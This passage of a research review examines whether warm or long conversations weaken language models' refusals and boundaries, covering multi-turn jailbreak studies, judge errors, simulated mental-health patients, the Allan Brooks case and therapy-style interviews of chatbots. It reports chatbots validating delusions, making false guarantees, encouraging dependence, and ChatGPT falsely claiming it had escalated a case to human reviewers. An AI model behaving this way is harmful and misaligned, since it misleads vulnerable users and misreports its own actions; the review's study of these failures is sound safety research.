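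Extra attempts can't account for the change in GPT-4o mini. At 0.7% per try, a user would need about 58 independent tries to reach 33.5%, far more than the number of messages in these conversations. So for some models, the preceding conversation can greatly change the response to a request. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's results barely changed, and for two of the OpenAI models, conversation history made the offensive requests less likely to succeed.

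The result is weak evidence about rapport, because the history gave the model a respectable-looking pretext for the questions and moved step by step towards the forbidden one, rather than showing empathy. Kumarappan and Mujoo also had no neutral control, so their figures don't separate the effect of the pretext from the effect of having talked about the subject for a while.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, argue more broadly that turns matter, reporting that six-turn conversations outdid single messages by up to 44.8 points in some categories of harm. However, their comparison is biased towards the conversations. A different program wrote the single messages, and the team had kept the conversations because they succeeded against test models. The 44.8 points also come from the five categories in which single messages had done worst. Categories picked for low scores tend to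 include some that scored low by chance, so almost any second measurement would look better.

### Neutral talk can make a model less willing

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that a neutral exchange before a request lowered compliance, which is evidence against the idea that extra turns alone wear models down. The study is named after a sales technique in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. It used 60 questions that each asked for one critical opinion about a kind of institution, such as which one deserves a particular accusation. In one condition, the models first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic, and compliance with the opinion question fell in all nine, by 17.8 points overall. In Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 24.7% to 0.7%.

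Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop with technical conversations. On 75 requests, compliance fell from 74.2% when the models were asked directly to 57.2% after a neutral dialogue that worked through the task in stages. The comparison is less exact because the last message in the dialogue asked for another version of the work instead of repeating the original request. Still, the models seem to have used the history, since 54% of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that still complied.

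Both studies used short histories, so they don't rule out that fifty neutral messages would weaken refusals by pushing the developer's instructions far back in the transcript. They do show that adding turns doesn't always have the same effect. A factual question may set a factual tone and make an unsupported accusation look out of place. A dialogue that breaks a security task into parts may make the task's purpose easier to see.

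Compliance also depends on what the model appears to have agreed to earlier. When Yang and colleagues wrote an acceptance of the same question into the transcript, compliance with the ambiguous requests was 81.0%, nearly six points above the direct rate. In a smaller test with transcripts of matched length, the models complied 42% of the time after a refusal, 68% after apparently accepting an unrelated task, and 77% after apparently accepting the same one.

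The persuasion experiments described earlier fit this pattern. In the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, the most effective of the seven principles was commitment, which relied on a scripted earlier act of compliance. It raised the share of requests that GPT-5 mini didn't refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. Praise, which is much closer to rapport, was among the least effective.

In a friendly conversation, the model agrees to one small request after another, such as giving advice, making a joke, or helping word a text message to a sister. If it later complies with a request it should have refused, the cause could be that it had agreed to those earlier requests, rather than the warmth of the conversation. A brisk conversation with as many small requests might have worked equally well.

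### Attempt limits and judges change the ranking

Many published success rates for multi-turn jailbreaks come from studies that set their own limits on attempts and used their own judges. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn methods under the same limits and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, the method that had scored highest under its original rules fell from 92.5% to 44.7% and ranked third. The method that had ranked fourth fell from 74.2% to 67.3% and ranked first. The choice of judge could matter even more than the number of attempts. For one method, requiring all three judges to agree cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 86.8% to 17.6%, with the same number of attempts allowed.

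Nguyen and colleagues found an even wider gap. One method succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without refusal phrases counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when an AI judge assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. AI judges are not always reliable either. In *MultiBreak*, human raters agreed with one of the two main AI judges on only 13% of the replies from a small DeepSeek model.

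Judging errors accumulate with more attempts, just as real lapses do. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless replies as successes. If a user makes ten attempts on a model that never produces a harmful reply, the judge will report at least one success about 40% of the time. A long conversation scored at every turn can therefore look dangerous because the judge had more chances to make a mistake.

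Errors do even more damage when they differ between the conditions in an experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship for a single try:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Imagine that a model really gives way 10% of the time after both warm and neutral conversations, and that the judge recognises 90% of those lapses. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of the refusals after a neutral conversation, the measured rate is 13.5%. If the model's refusals after a warm conversation are so gentle and helpful in tone that the judge wrongly passes 15% of them, the measured rate is 22.5%. The experiment would then report a nine-point effect of rapport where there is none.

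### What a clean test would need

A clean test would send the same final request, word for word, after a warm conversation, after a neutral control conversation, and with no prior conversation. The neutral conversation should match the warm one in length, topic and number of small favours, so that the two differ only in warmth. Each condition would get the same number of independent attempts.

The judge should see only the request and the final reply. Even then, an affectionate reply reveals which conversation came before it. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the judge check for specific forbidden content instead of rating the reply as a whole. They would also need people to check a sample of the verdicts from each opening.

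The difference between the warm and neutral conversations would measure the effect of rapport. The condition with no opening is also necessary, because the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In the door-in-the-face study, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 29.8% of the opinion questions when asked directly, 0.3% after the neutral question, and 13.8% after it had refused a larger request. The refused request seems to have raised compliance by 13.5 points over the neutral question, but compliance was still 16 points lower than when the model was asked directly. Rapport could show the same pattern, with friendly talk producing more compliance than neutral talk but less than asking directly.

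A modest effect will show only on requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes fulfils, and these are scarce. The door-in-the-face study retried requests from public test sets that a model had refused, leaving out the most harmful ones, and between 1.9% and 15.0% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. Testing only these borderline requests would give the best chance of detecting an effect, but it would exaggerate the danger to firm refusals, so researchers should report results for borderline and firmly refused requests separately.

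They would also need a fairly large sample. A simple comparison needs about 680 independent replies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. Spreading these over many requests is better than repeating a few, because replies to different requests vary more than repeated replies to the same request.

None of the studies found so far meets all these requirements. The Ghent experiment on trust kept the argument fixed after friendly talk but included no neutral conversation and no refusals. Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison had no warmth and no neutral control. The door-in-the-face study comes closest, with identical final requests, a neutral opening, ten attempts per question in each condition, and two AI judges that had no access to the condition or the earlier turns. But its main treatment was a refused request, and its questions asked for opinions rather than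 dangerous information. Researchers could get much of the missing evidence by replacing the refused request with a sympathetic conversation, lengthening the neutral opening to match, and adding requests that models should refuse.

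## What happens in long conversations with distressed users?

In the experiments so far, someone wanted a model to do or concede something. Most people who confide in a chatbot only want comfort, and the danger is that the model will give too much of it. The evidence on these conversations comes from simulated patients, real conversations that ended badly, and one study of fairly healthy older adults. It mostly concerns professional boundaries and beliefs the model fails to correct, rather than refusals.

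### When comfort turns into agreement

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible, and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT they can drive around the clock. A clinician could acknowledge the elation without accepting the plan. ChatGPT might instead explore the idea with friendly curiosity, which OpenAI conceded could subtly reinforce it. The company was working on an update to make the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest.

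The line is harder to see when the person is anxious, because reassurance that seems kind can leave them needing more of it. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that certainty brings only brief relief to people with panic disorder, illness anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. It also makes uncertainty harder to tolerate, so they ask again and can end up in a cycle of avoidance and checking. If someone with panic attacks asks whether their heart is about to stop, a good therapist therefore validates the fear without promising that it won't happen.

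In *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, Anvari and Wehbe argue that clinical empathy includes confronting a patient's distorted thinking, and that constant agreement amounts to collusion. They cite Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders that began giving weight-loss tips after it gained generative AI features. They attribute such failures to training that rewards politeness and agreement. These are arguments from a position paper rather than findings.

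A model's replies can be inappropriate taken together even if no single reply looks wrong. When people or programs compare replies to one message at a time, as in the counseling data that Zhang and colleagues collected, they will often choose a soothing reply. Such comparisons don't penalize the fifth soothing reply in a row, and a person who still feels desperate will probably ask for more.

Chandra and colleagues call one form of the validation spiral the Empathy-Validation Trap. A user who feels heard discloses something darker, and the chatbot validates that too. By turns 12 to 15, the simulated users were more hopeless than at the start, and the chatbots were still only validating their feelings. Validation spirals accounted for 19 of the 67 failures in the study, more than any other category. The trap recurred in five of the six models tested in a follow-up. All three chatbots in the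 original study did well on single-message tests but missed suicidal thoughts that users expressed indirectly over several turns.

The patient in the study was a language model, and at each turn a search program chose its behaviour from six options, one of which was to escalate its distress. Under the simulation's rules, empathic replies lowered the patient's distress. The growing despair may therefore reflect the program's choices more than the chatbot's replies, so the study doesn't show that validation made anyone more hopeless.

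Three mental health practitioners read 12 of the transcripts without category labels. All three found the trap transcripts concerning and rated their severity at 3.8 out of 5 on average. However, the sample included only two transcripts from each category and no conversations that had gone well, so nobody knows how often the practitioners would have found an ordinary conversation concerning too.

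### Fifty simulated patients

Cheng and colleagues measured when such lapses begin. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote profiles of 50 virtual patients. Each profile included the person's background and mental state, a vulnerability in their thinking, a plan for up to 20 rounds of conversation, and the replies that would count as a violation. One patient was a 24-year-old barista who equated validation with safety. Another was a newly sober 29-year-old father who distrusted the health system and wanted the chatbot to replace it.

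GPT-5.2 also played the patients, in conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Under fixed pressure, the patient began with everyday troubles and followed the planned escalation whatever the model replied. Under adaptive pressure, GPT-5.2 looked for signs that the model was softening and adjusted the patient's next message to them. Each patient talked to each model once under each kind of pressure, for 300 conversations in all. A conversation ended at the first violation.

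| Model | Violations, fixed pressure | Violations, adaptive pressure | Average turn of first violation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 88% | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 88% | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 88% | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 88.0% | 4.64 |

Adaptive pressure hardly changed how many conversations ended in a violation (132 of 150, against 131 under fixed pressure), but the first violation came 2.5 to 4.5 turns earlier, depending on the model. Under fixed pressure, it came at turn 8.21 on average. These turn figures are from the version of *Large Language Models in Multi-Turn Mental Health Dialogues* that a medical journal accepted in October 2026. The January preprint gave the fixed-pressure average as turn 9.21.

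The study looked for six kinds of violation: guaranteeing that all would be well, taking on a professional's role, encouraging the patient to depend on the chatbot, affirming a harmful belief, condoning self-harm, and giving direct medical advice. Guarantees were the most common, at 56.5% of violations under fixed pressure and 48.5% under adaptive pressure in the preprint. Taking on a professional's role came second there, but encouraging dependence came second in the accepted version. Direct medical advice was rare, usually below 15% for any given condition, and so was language that condoned self-harm.

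The kind of violation depended on the patient's condition. With panic disorder, every recorded violation was a guarantee. With substance use disorders, adaptive pressure always led to dependence, and with paranoia or delusions it always led the model to endorse a harmful belief. These patterns rest on few conversations, because the 50 profiles covered many conditions. But they make sense, since the model gave each patient too much of what they asked for. For example, Gemini agreed to be a "consistent partner" to the newly sober father for nightly, confidential check-ins.

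GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria in each patient's profile, played the patients, and judged every reply against those criteria, so the researchers needed an outside check. For the preprint, they read the logs for a random sample of 20 patients themselves. For the accepted version, a model from a different family reviewed 231 turns from 20 profiles without seeing the original verdicts, and the researchers settled disagreements. This audit confirmed 98.2% of the flagged violations. Agreement corrected for chance was κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The audit suggests that false alarms explain little of the result, but it doesn't show whether the criteria were clinically sensible. The study also counts a careless "you'll definitely be fine" and encouragement to self-harm as one violation each.

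Cheng and colleagues describe the pattern as gradual erosion, but the averages fit a simpler account nearly as well. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of a violation at every turn and that nothing wears down. For 87.3% of conversations to contain a violation within 20 turns,

1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.873

which gives p ≈ 9.8%. In that case, the first violation would come at about turn 7.3 on average, among the conversations that had one. The observed figure of 8.21 is only slightly later, as one would expect when patients open with small talk. So the fixed-pressure results don't show that a model at turn 15 is any weaker than it was at turn 5. They may only show that it has had more chances to slip.

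The adaptive results are also evidence against the idea that conversation length is the main cause of violations. The violation rate was almost the same, so the simple model again predicts a first violation after turn 7. But when patients pressed on the language model's weak points, the first violation came before turn 5.

For both kinds of pressure, we can't tell how much the warmth and emotional build-up contributed, because the study had no patients who asked for the same guarantees coldly or in their first message. There were significantly more violations in Chinese than in English. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Chinese speakers convey emotion and risk more implicitly, which may lead a model to miss the danger and offer comfort instead.

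*Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a related study with simulated clients, found that two models tuned for counseling, including the one Zhang and colleagues trained, were about as vulnerable as six general-purpose models.

Simulated patients differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They follow instructions to push the chatbot, and they never get bored, need sleep or call a friend instead. A real person might accept "I can't promise that" the first time. But real conversations can last for weeks instead of 20 rounds, and a real person may act on what the chatbot writes.

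### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for nearly a month in May 2025, is one of the best-documented real cases. His transcripts run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Steven Adler is a former OpenAI safety researcher who, according to Fortune (2025), publicly warned when he left that AI companies were racing ahead without adequate safety measures.

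ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. It treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. It also urged him to alert the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

When Brooks realised that none of this was true, he wanted to report it. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation within OpenAI. It later said that it had triggered a review by hand and that the case was awaiting human reviewers as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this and couldn't see whether any automatic flag existed. Like the guarantees in the simulated conversations, these replies told an upset person what he most needed to hear. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first personal reply explained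 how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

Adler also ran safety classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, on a sample of 200 messages. Futurism reported that OpenAI had developed these classifiers with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released them publicly earlier that year. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, it is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on conversations at the time.

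The classifiers could therefore have drawn attention to this conversation if someone had been using them. Without a comparison sample, however, it's unclear how many other conversations they would also have flagged, and the percentages are hard to interpret. Someone who spends an evening getting help with a spreadsheet may also get a lot of agreement. If ordinary conversations scored 80% on agreement, 85% would mean little, but if they scored 10%, it would be a clear warning. A single percentage for the whole sample also can't show gradual erosion, because it doesn't show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable over the month or had been that way from the start.

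### What OpenAI has acknowledged, and what plaintiffs allege

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long time, it might give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. This admission is important because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher. However, OpenAI gave no rates and didn't separate the effect of emotional talk from that of length.

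After an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further changes had improved safe responses in internal tests of long conversations, by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. A rate can rise by 50% only if it starts at two thirds or less, so unless the models had got worse in the meantime, the new tests were much harder than the ones that produced the 95% figure. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT fails in practice.

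The lawsuits concern conversations in which it allegedly failed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for homework help. By March he was telling it that it was his only friend, according to transcripts his family gave to PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). His parents sued in August 2025. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*, they claim that ChatGPT validated his thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his suicide.

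Many more suits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, filed three more in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two on behalf of people who say the chatbot caused their psychosis. The group expected these three suits to join a proceeding in San Francisco that coordinates such cases.

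On October 14, 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated their suits and the complaints share long identical passages, so they are closer to one argument than to eight independent assessments. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a suit by Texas.

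*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight states argue OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. On this account, the chatbot's friendliness weakened users' judgement, whereas the usual worry is that rapport from users weakens the chatbot's refusals. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for younger users, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

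Plaintiffs were still filing new cases in October 2026, and their complaints are allegations. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has settled. Courts have also refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. These developments make it easier to sue, but they don't establish what caused any particular death or breakdown.

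### How much can the worst cases show?

Brooks's transcripts and the lawsuits show that serious failures happen, but not how often, or whether warm conversations produce more of them. These cases became public because something went wrong. People who were helped by a long conversation have no reason to sue, and a user who leaves after a foolish reply is unlikely to make the news.

This selection is severe because so many people use chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer reported from the same research that about 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal intent and the same share show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with suicidal intent. In groups this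 large, some people will come to harm whatever a chatbot replies, and some of them will have been writing to it shortly before. Lawyers and journalists can therefore find dozens of terrible transcripts whether or not the chatbot makes such outcomes more common, and even if it makes them less common.

Replies such as a false claim to have alerted human reviewers are wrong whatever the outcome. But to find out whether emotional conversations make them more likely, researchers would need to take a random sample of long conversations, including ones that ended well, and score each one in full without knowing the outcome. OpenAI comes closest, because it measures ordinary traffic. It estimated that the October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in mental health conversations by 65%. That is a relative reduction across all kinds of these conversations, so it doesn't show whether the longer or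 warmer ones were worse.

### Older adults talking about their lives

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results, from participants who were not chosen because of a disaster. The researchers built a spoken assistant called ARC on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had 80 people aged 65 to 80 talk to it at home over three days. Each session had a goal, a plan and an endpoint. An AI model then labeled ARC's replies as "drift" when they departed from the plan, which is different from the persona drift that researchers measure inside models.

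| Session | Drift, estimate for a typical session | Drift, all replies | Required therapeutic components delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical wellness | 12.7% | 24.4% | 54.1% |
| Memory and thinking skills | 4.4% | 11.4% | 80.4% |
| Memory and thinking check-in | 4.2% | 11.5% | 92.2% |
| Mental health check-in | 2.6% | 7.9% | 90.9% |
| Social wellness | 1.0% | 5.2% | 59.0% |
| Reminiscence | 0.4% | 2.0% | 85.5% |

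The estimates for a typical session are lower than the overall shares because a minority of sessions contained most of the drift. On either measure, the most personal conversations stayed closest to the plan. The reminiscence sessions, about meaningful memories, and the social sessions, about family and friends, drifted much less than the sessions about exercise and sleep, so personal talk doesn't inevitably make a model drift.

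But the participants were not in crisis. Viranda and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and most had used ChatGPT before. They averaged 2.85 out of 15 on a depression scale, although 18 of the 80 scored at or above its screening cutoff. Sessions lasted six minutes on average, and nobody was told to push for guarantees. The results apply to brief, structured conversations with fairly healthy people, which differ greatly from Brooks's month with ChatGPT.

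The ranking of sessions may also reflect what each plan allowed. In reminiscence sessions, the assistant is supposed to listen and encourage, so a warm, open-ended reply is appropriate. Physical wellness sessions probably give it more chances to overstep, for example by giving medical advice. Boundary violations appeared in 49 of the 65 stretches of drift in those sessions. Drift there rose from 3% of replies in the first tenth of a session to 38% about two thirds of the way through. A conversation can evidently go off course in a few minutes without much emotion, though the researchers didn't formally test the upward trend.

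The labels are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. In a check of 12 sessions, the AI labeler flagged only 15 of the 30 replies that human reviewers counted as drift, though it flagged no others. On another set of 36 sessions, its drift rates agreed poorly with the human ones. Viranda and colleagues therefore treat the results based on these labels as exploratory.

The social sessions rarely left the plan, but the last column of the table shows that they delivered only 59% of the therapeutic components it required, which came from methods for building motivation and turning it into action. Drift measures what an assistant does wrong, not what it leaves out. If the plan calls for listening, a chatbot could listen for an hour with hardly any measured drift. The validation spirals that Chandra and colleagues found consist largely of such omissions.

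## What happens when the user plays the therapist and the model the client?

Several leading models describe themselves as anxious, ashamed or trapped when a user asks about their past, fears and rules and accepts whatever they reply. Researchers have measured these self-descriptions in some detail but have not tested whether a model in the client's role also refuses less often.

### Sydney's shadow self

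The best-known case predates the research. On Valentine's Day 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, tried the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. He told The Ringer (2023) that the conversation lasted about two hours and was about 10,000 words long. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot wrote early on that it wasn't stressed, but that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry". It gave the example of jokes that demean a religion or ethnic group, which it refused to write. Roose then asked whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality.

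Roose reported in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, then told him about fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It wrote that it wanted to break its makers' rules and become human. Later it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone (Mollman, 2023) and so was not simply being kind to it. A fantasy about hacking contains no instructions for hacking, so the clearest lapses were in professional boundaries rather than refusals.

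Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside the intended tone. According to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*, the company blamed long sessions, which could confuse the model, and the model's tendency to reflect the tone of the questions. Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns. A single conversation can't show whether length, tone or subject matter had the most effect.

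### Three models on the couch

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of conversation into a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, a researcher played the therapist and asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini questions from a public list for clinicians, covering early experiences, relationships, failure and the future. The therapist offered reassurance and reflected the answers back. No question suggested that training had been painful, though the therapist followed up when a model raised the subject. In the second stage, the models stayed in the client's role and filled in questionnaires that clinicians use to screen people for anxiety, depression, shame and other problems.

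Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all produced life stories. Gemini compared the people who trained it to strict parents, and Grok described hitting "invisible walls". ChatGPT was more guarded, but described a strain between helping people and having to stop them. Claude repeatedly declined the role, replying that it had no feelings to report and turning the concern back to the user.

The questionnaire scores depended on how the researchers presented the questions. The table gives results for the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more indicates moderate anxiety, and 15 or more indicates severe anxiety.

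| Model and mode | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and gave healthy answers, while Gemini's scores rose. On a separate worry scale, the score for ChatGPT's Extended mode fell from the maximum of 80 to the minimum of 16. Each combination has only one score, so small differences mean little, but a change across the whole scale is hard to reconcile with a lasting state of worry inside the model.

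### Warmth or the client's role?

In the July 2026 version of the paper, Khadangi and colleagues added four experiments with 525 sessions in all. One experiment varied the interviewer's manner and ended each session with the GAD-7, asked one question at a time. They ran 25 sessions with each manner, spread over two versions of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini.

| Interviewer's manner | Role given to the model | Average GAD-7 | Moderate or severe |
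|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | Client | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapist, who asks for more balanced answers | Client | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interviewer | Respondent | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interviewer who sets boundaries | None stated | 0.00 | 0% |

The models could name the questionnaire afterwards in every session, so recognising it isn't enough to produce a healthy score. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the relationship controls the answers, and they regard warm framing as a way to attack a model. But the instructions told the model it was a therapy client in both high-scoring conditions and in neither low-scoring one. In the boundary condition, they also invited the model to say it had no inner life if claiming one would be misleading. The scores could therefore reflect the role the instructions gave the model, with warmth adding little.

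Another of the four experiments, which varied the role and the warmth separately, supports that interpretation. Across 200 sessions, the researchers counted how often the answers touched on eleven themes, including shame, fear of replacement and pressure from evaluation. Putting the model in therapy instead of an ordinary biographical interview raised the count by half a standard deviation. Warmth lowered the count slightly on average, by an amount that chance could explain, but lowered Gemini's a great deal. These results don't support the idea that warmth draws out more confessions, though they can't show what caused the anxiety scores, because this experiment didn't include the GAD-7.

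After each answer in the cognitive therapy sessions, the researchers asked the model to find a sweeping negative belief in what it had written and restate the answer in a more balanced way. The reframed answers touched on 28% fewer themes, but this drop is hard to interpret because they were also much shorter. They ran three to five sentences instead of eight to twelve, which alone would reduce the count.

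### GPT-4 and the relaxation exercises

A model can also give anxious answers without a therapist. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a questionnaire of 20 statements about how a person feels at the moment, such as "I am tense". Scores range from 20 to 80, and a score of 45 or higher counts as high anxiety in people.

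GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no other text. After reading a story of about 300 words about a traumatic experience, it averaged 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for a story about a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4, still well above the 30.8 baseline. The most effective exercise was one that ChatGPT had written for chatbots.

The researchers also tried neutral texts, which raised the scores less than any of the traumatic stories did and lowered them less than any of the exercises did. So the emotional content of the text affected the scores, not just the added text. Few of the rapport studies have a control this good.

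The scores can't show that GPT-4 was in an anxious state that lasted from one answer to the next, because the researchers sent each of the 20 statements separately and pasted the story in front of it every time. The stories were also in the first person, so a model that has just read about an ambush and must then rate the statement "I am tense" may simply answer for the narrator. The exercise makes the answers calmer, but it also puts a calmer passage just before the question.

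Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor and don't suggest that GPT-4 has human emotions. They propose that relaxation texts could counteract the biases that earlier work had found after upsetting prompts, but they measured only questionnaire scores. The University of Zurich, where some of the team work, listed longer conversations and effects on performance among the open questions. The team tested only GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

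### A stable self or a familiar scene?

One reading of these results is that therapy-style questions bring out something stable in the model that ordinary questions miss. Khadangi and colleagues favour a version of this reading, arguing that the models have a lasting tendency to describe themselves in terms of training, evaluation and constraint, and that the interviewer's manner determines whether this comes out as confession or as technical description. They do not claim that the models are conscious or suffer.

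The competing interpretation is that the model is continuing a scene. Its training text contains many therapy sessions and memoirs, in which clients who are gently asked about their childhood usually reveal a difficult one. McGregor (2023) interpreted the Bing conversation this way in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, comparing the chatbot to an improvising actor who accepts whatever a partner offers and builds on it.

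Some evidence favours stability across conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that Sydney had rattled users even before the new Bing launched, so Roose didn't create the character in one evening. In Khadangi and colleagues' experiments, the themes came up 96.4% as often when every question went into a new chat, so a long build-up isn't needed to produce them. Keeping the chat history did lead to slightly more themes as the interview went on, with a gap of about 0.7 themes per answer by the tenth question.

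But each new chat repeated the instructions that set up the interview, so this test removed the conversation history but kept the interview setup. Khadangi and colleagues also point out that the first answers contained as many themes without the history as with it. The counts were bound to match, because at that stage the models had received the same text in both conditions.

The other evidence for stability has similar gaps. Telling the models midway that their history involved no shame or punishment didn't reduce the themes, but Khadangi and colleagues concede that naming those ideas may have revived them. The themes also came up in a performance review with no therapist, but that review asked the same seven questions as the therapy sessions, including ones about a recurring fear and a time the model had failed.

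The count includes plain facts, which makes the self-description look more stable than it is. A model that writes that it learned from data and has limits scores on two themes without describing any distress. When the researchers told models to write in the third person and avoid emotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers. Limits still came up in 99% of them and training in 60%, and the total hardly changed. The themes that persisted are largely true of any chat model, while the descriptions of suffering depended on the instructions.

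Research on simulated patients also fits the scene reading. Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAct*, report that models playing therapy clients disclose too readily, accept reframes without resistance and resolve their main problem in a single session. *Words Caught in the Heart* (2026) adds that simulated clients can explain their difficulties more clearly than a real client could. Gemini's account of itself was similarly tidy. It traced its fear of error to a public mistake about the James Webb telescope and coined the name "Verificophobia" for the condition. The mistake was widely reported, so this detail could have come from news coverage. The comparison is imperfect because *Words Caught in the Heart* attributes the excessive clarity partly to the clinical case notes that simulators work from, and Gemini had none.

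The instructions addressed each model by its product name, which could explain why the same worries about training came up every time. A novelist asked to write a therapy session for Gemini would probably also describe its training as a childhood. So the absence of problems such as a divorce or a cruel father doesn't rule out that the models were borrowing the scene.

A model can also describe itself consistently because its developer taught it to, without observing anything about itself. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model, describes about 20 hours of sessions with an outside psychiatrist. Unlike the Claude that declined the client's role, this one took part, and the psychiatrist found consistent concerns about loneliness, identity and having to earn its worth. Anthropic separately traced the model's frequent statements of uncertainty about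 its own experience to their likely sources in the training data, and often found material written to shape Claude's character.

A model's self-descriptions may not reveal stable dispositions, since they can fail to predict what it does and can change with how a question is framed. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed Mythos Preview for the same report, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not pick them over concrete and simple ones. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred changes for its own benefit over a small service to a user 47% of the time when asked plainly. That rose to 80% when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90% with a note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

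The scene reading therefore explains the emotional part of these accounts better, while the factual part is stable for ordinary reasons. Khadangi and colleagues propose interviewing a model under another model's name, which could separate the two further. If Grok, introduced as Gemini, gave Gemini's life story, the story would be part of the role.

### Does a model in the client's role refuse less?

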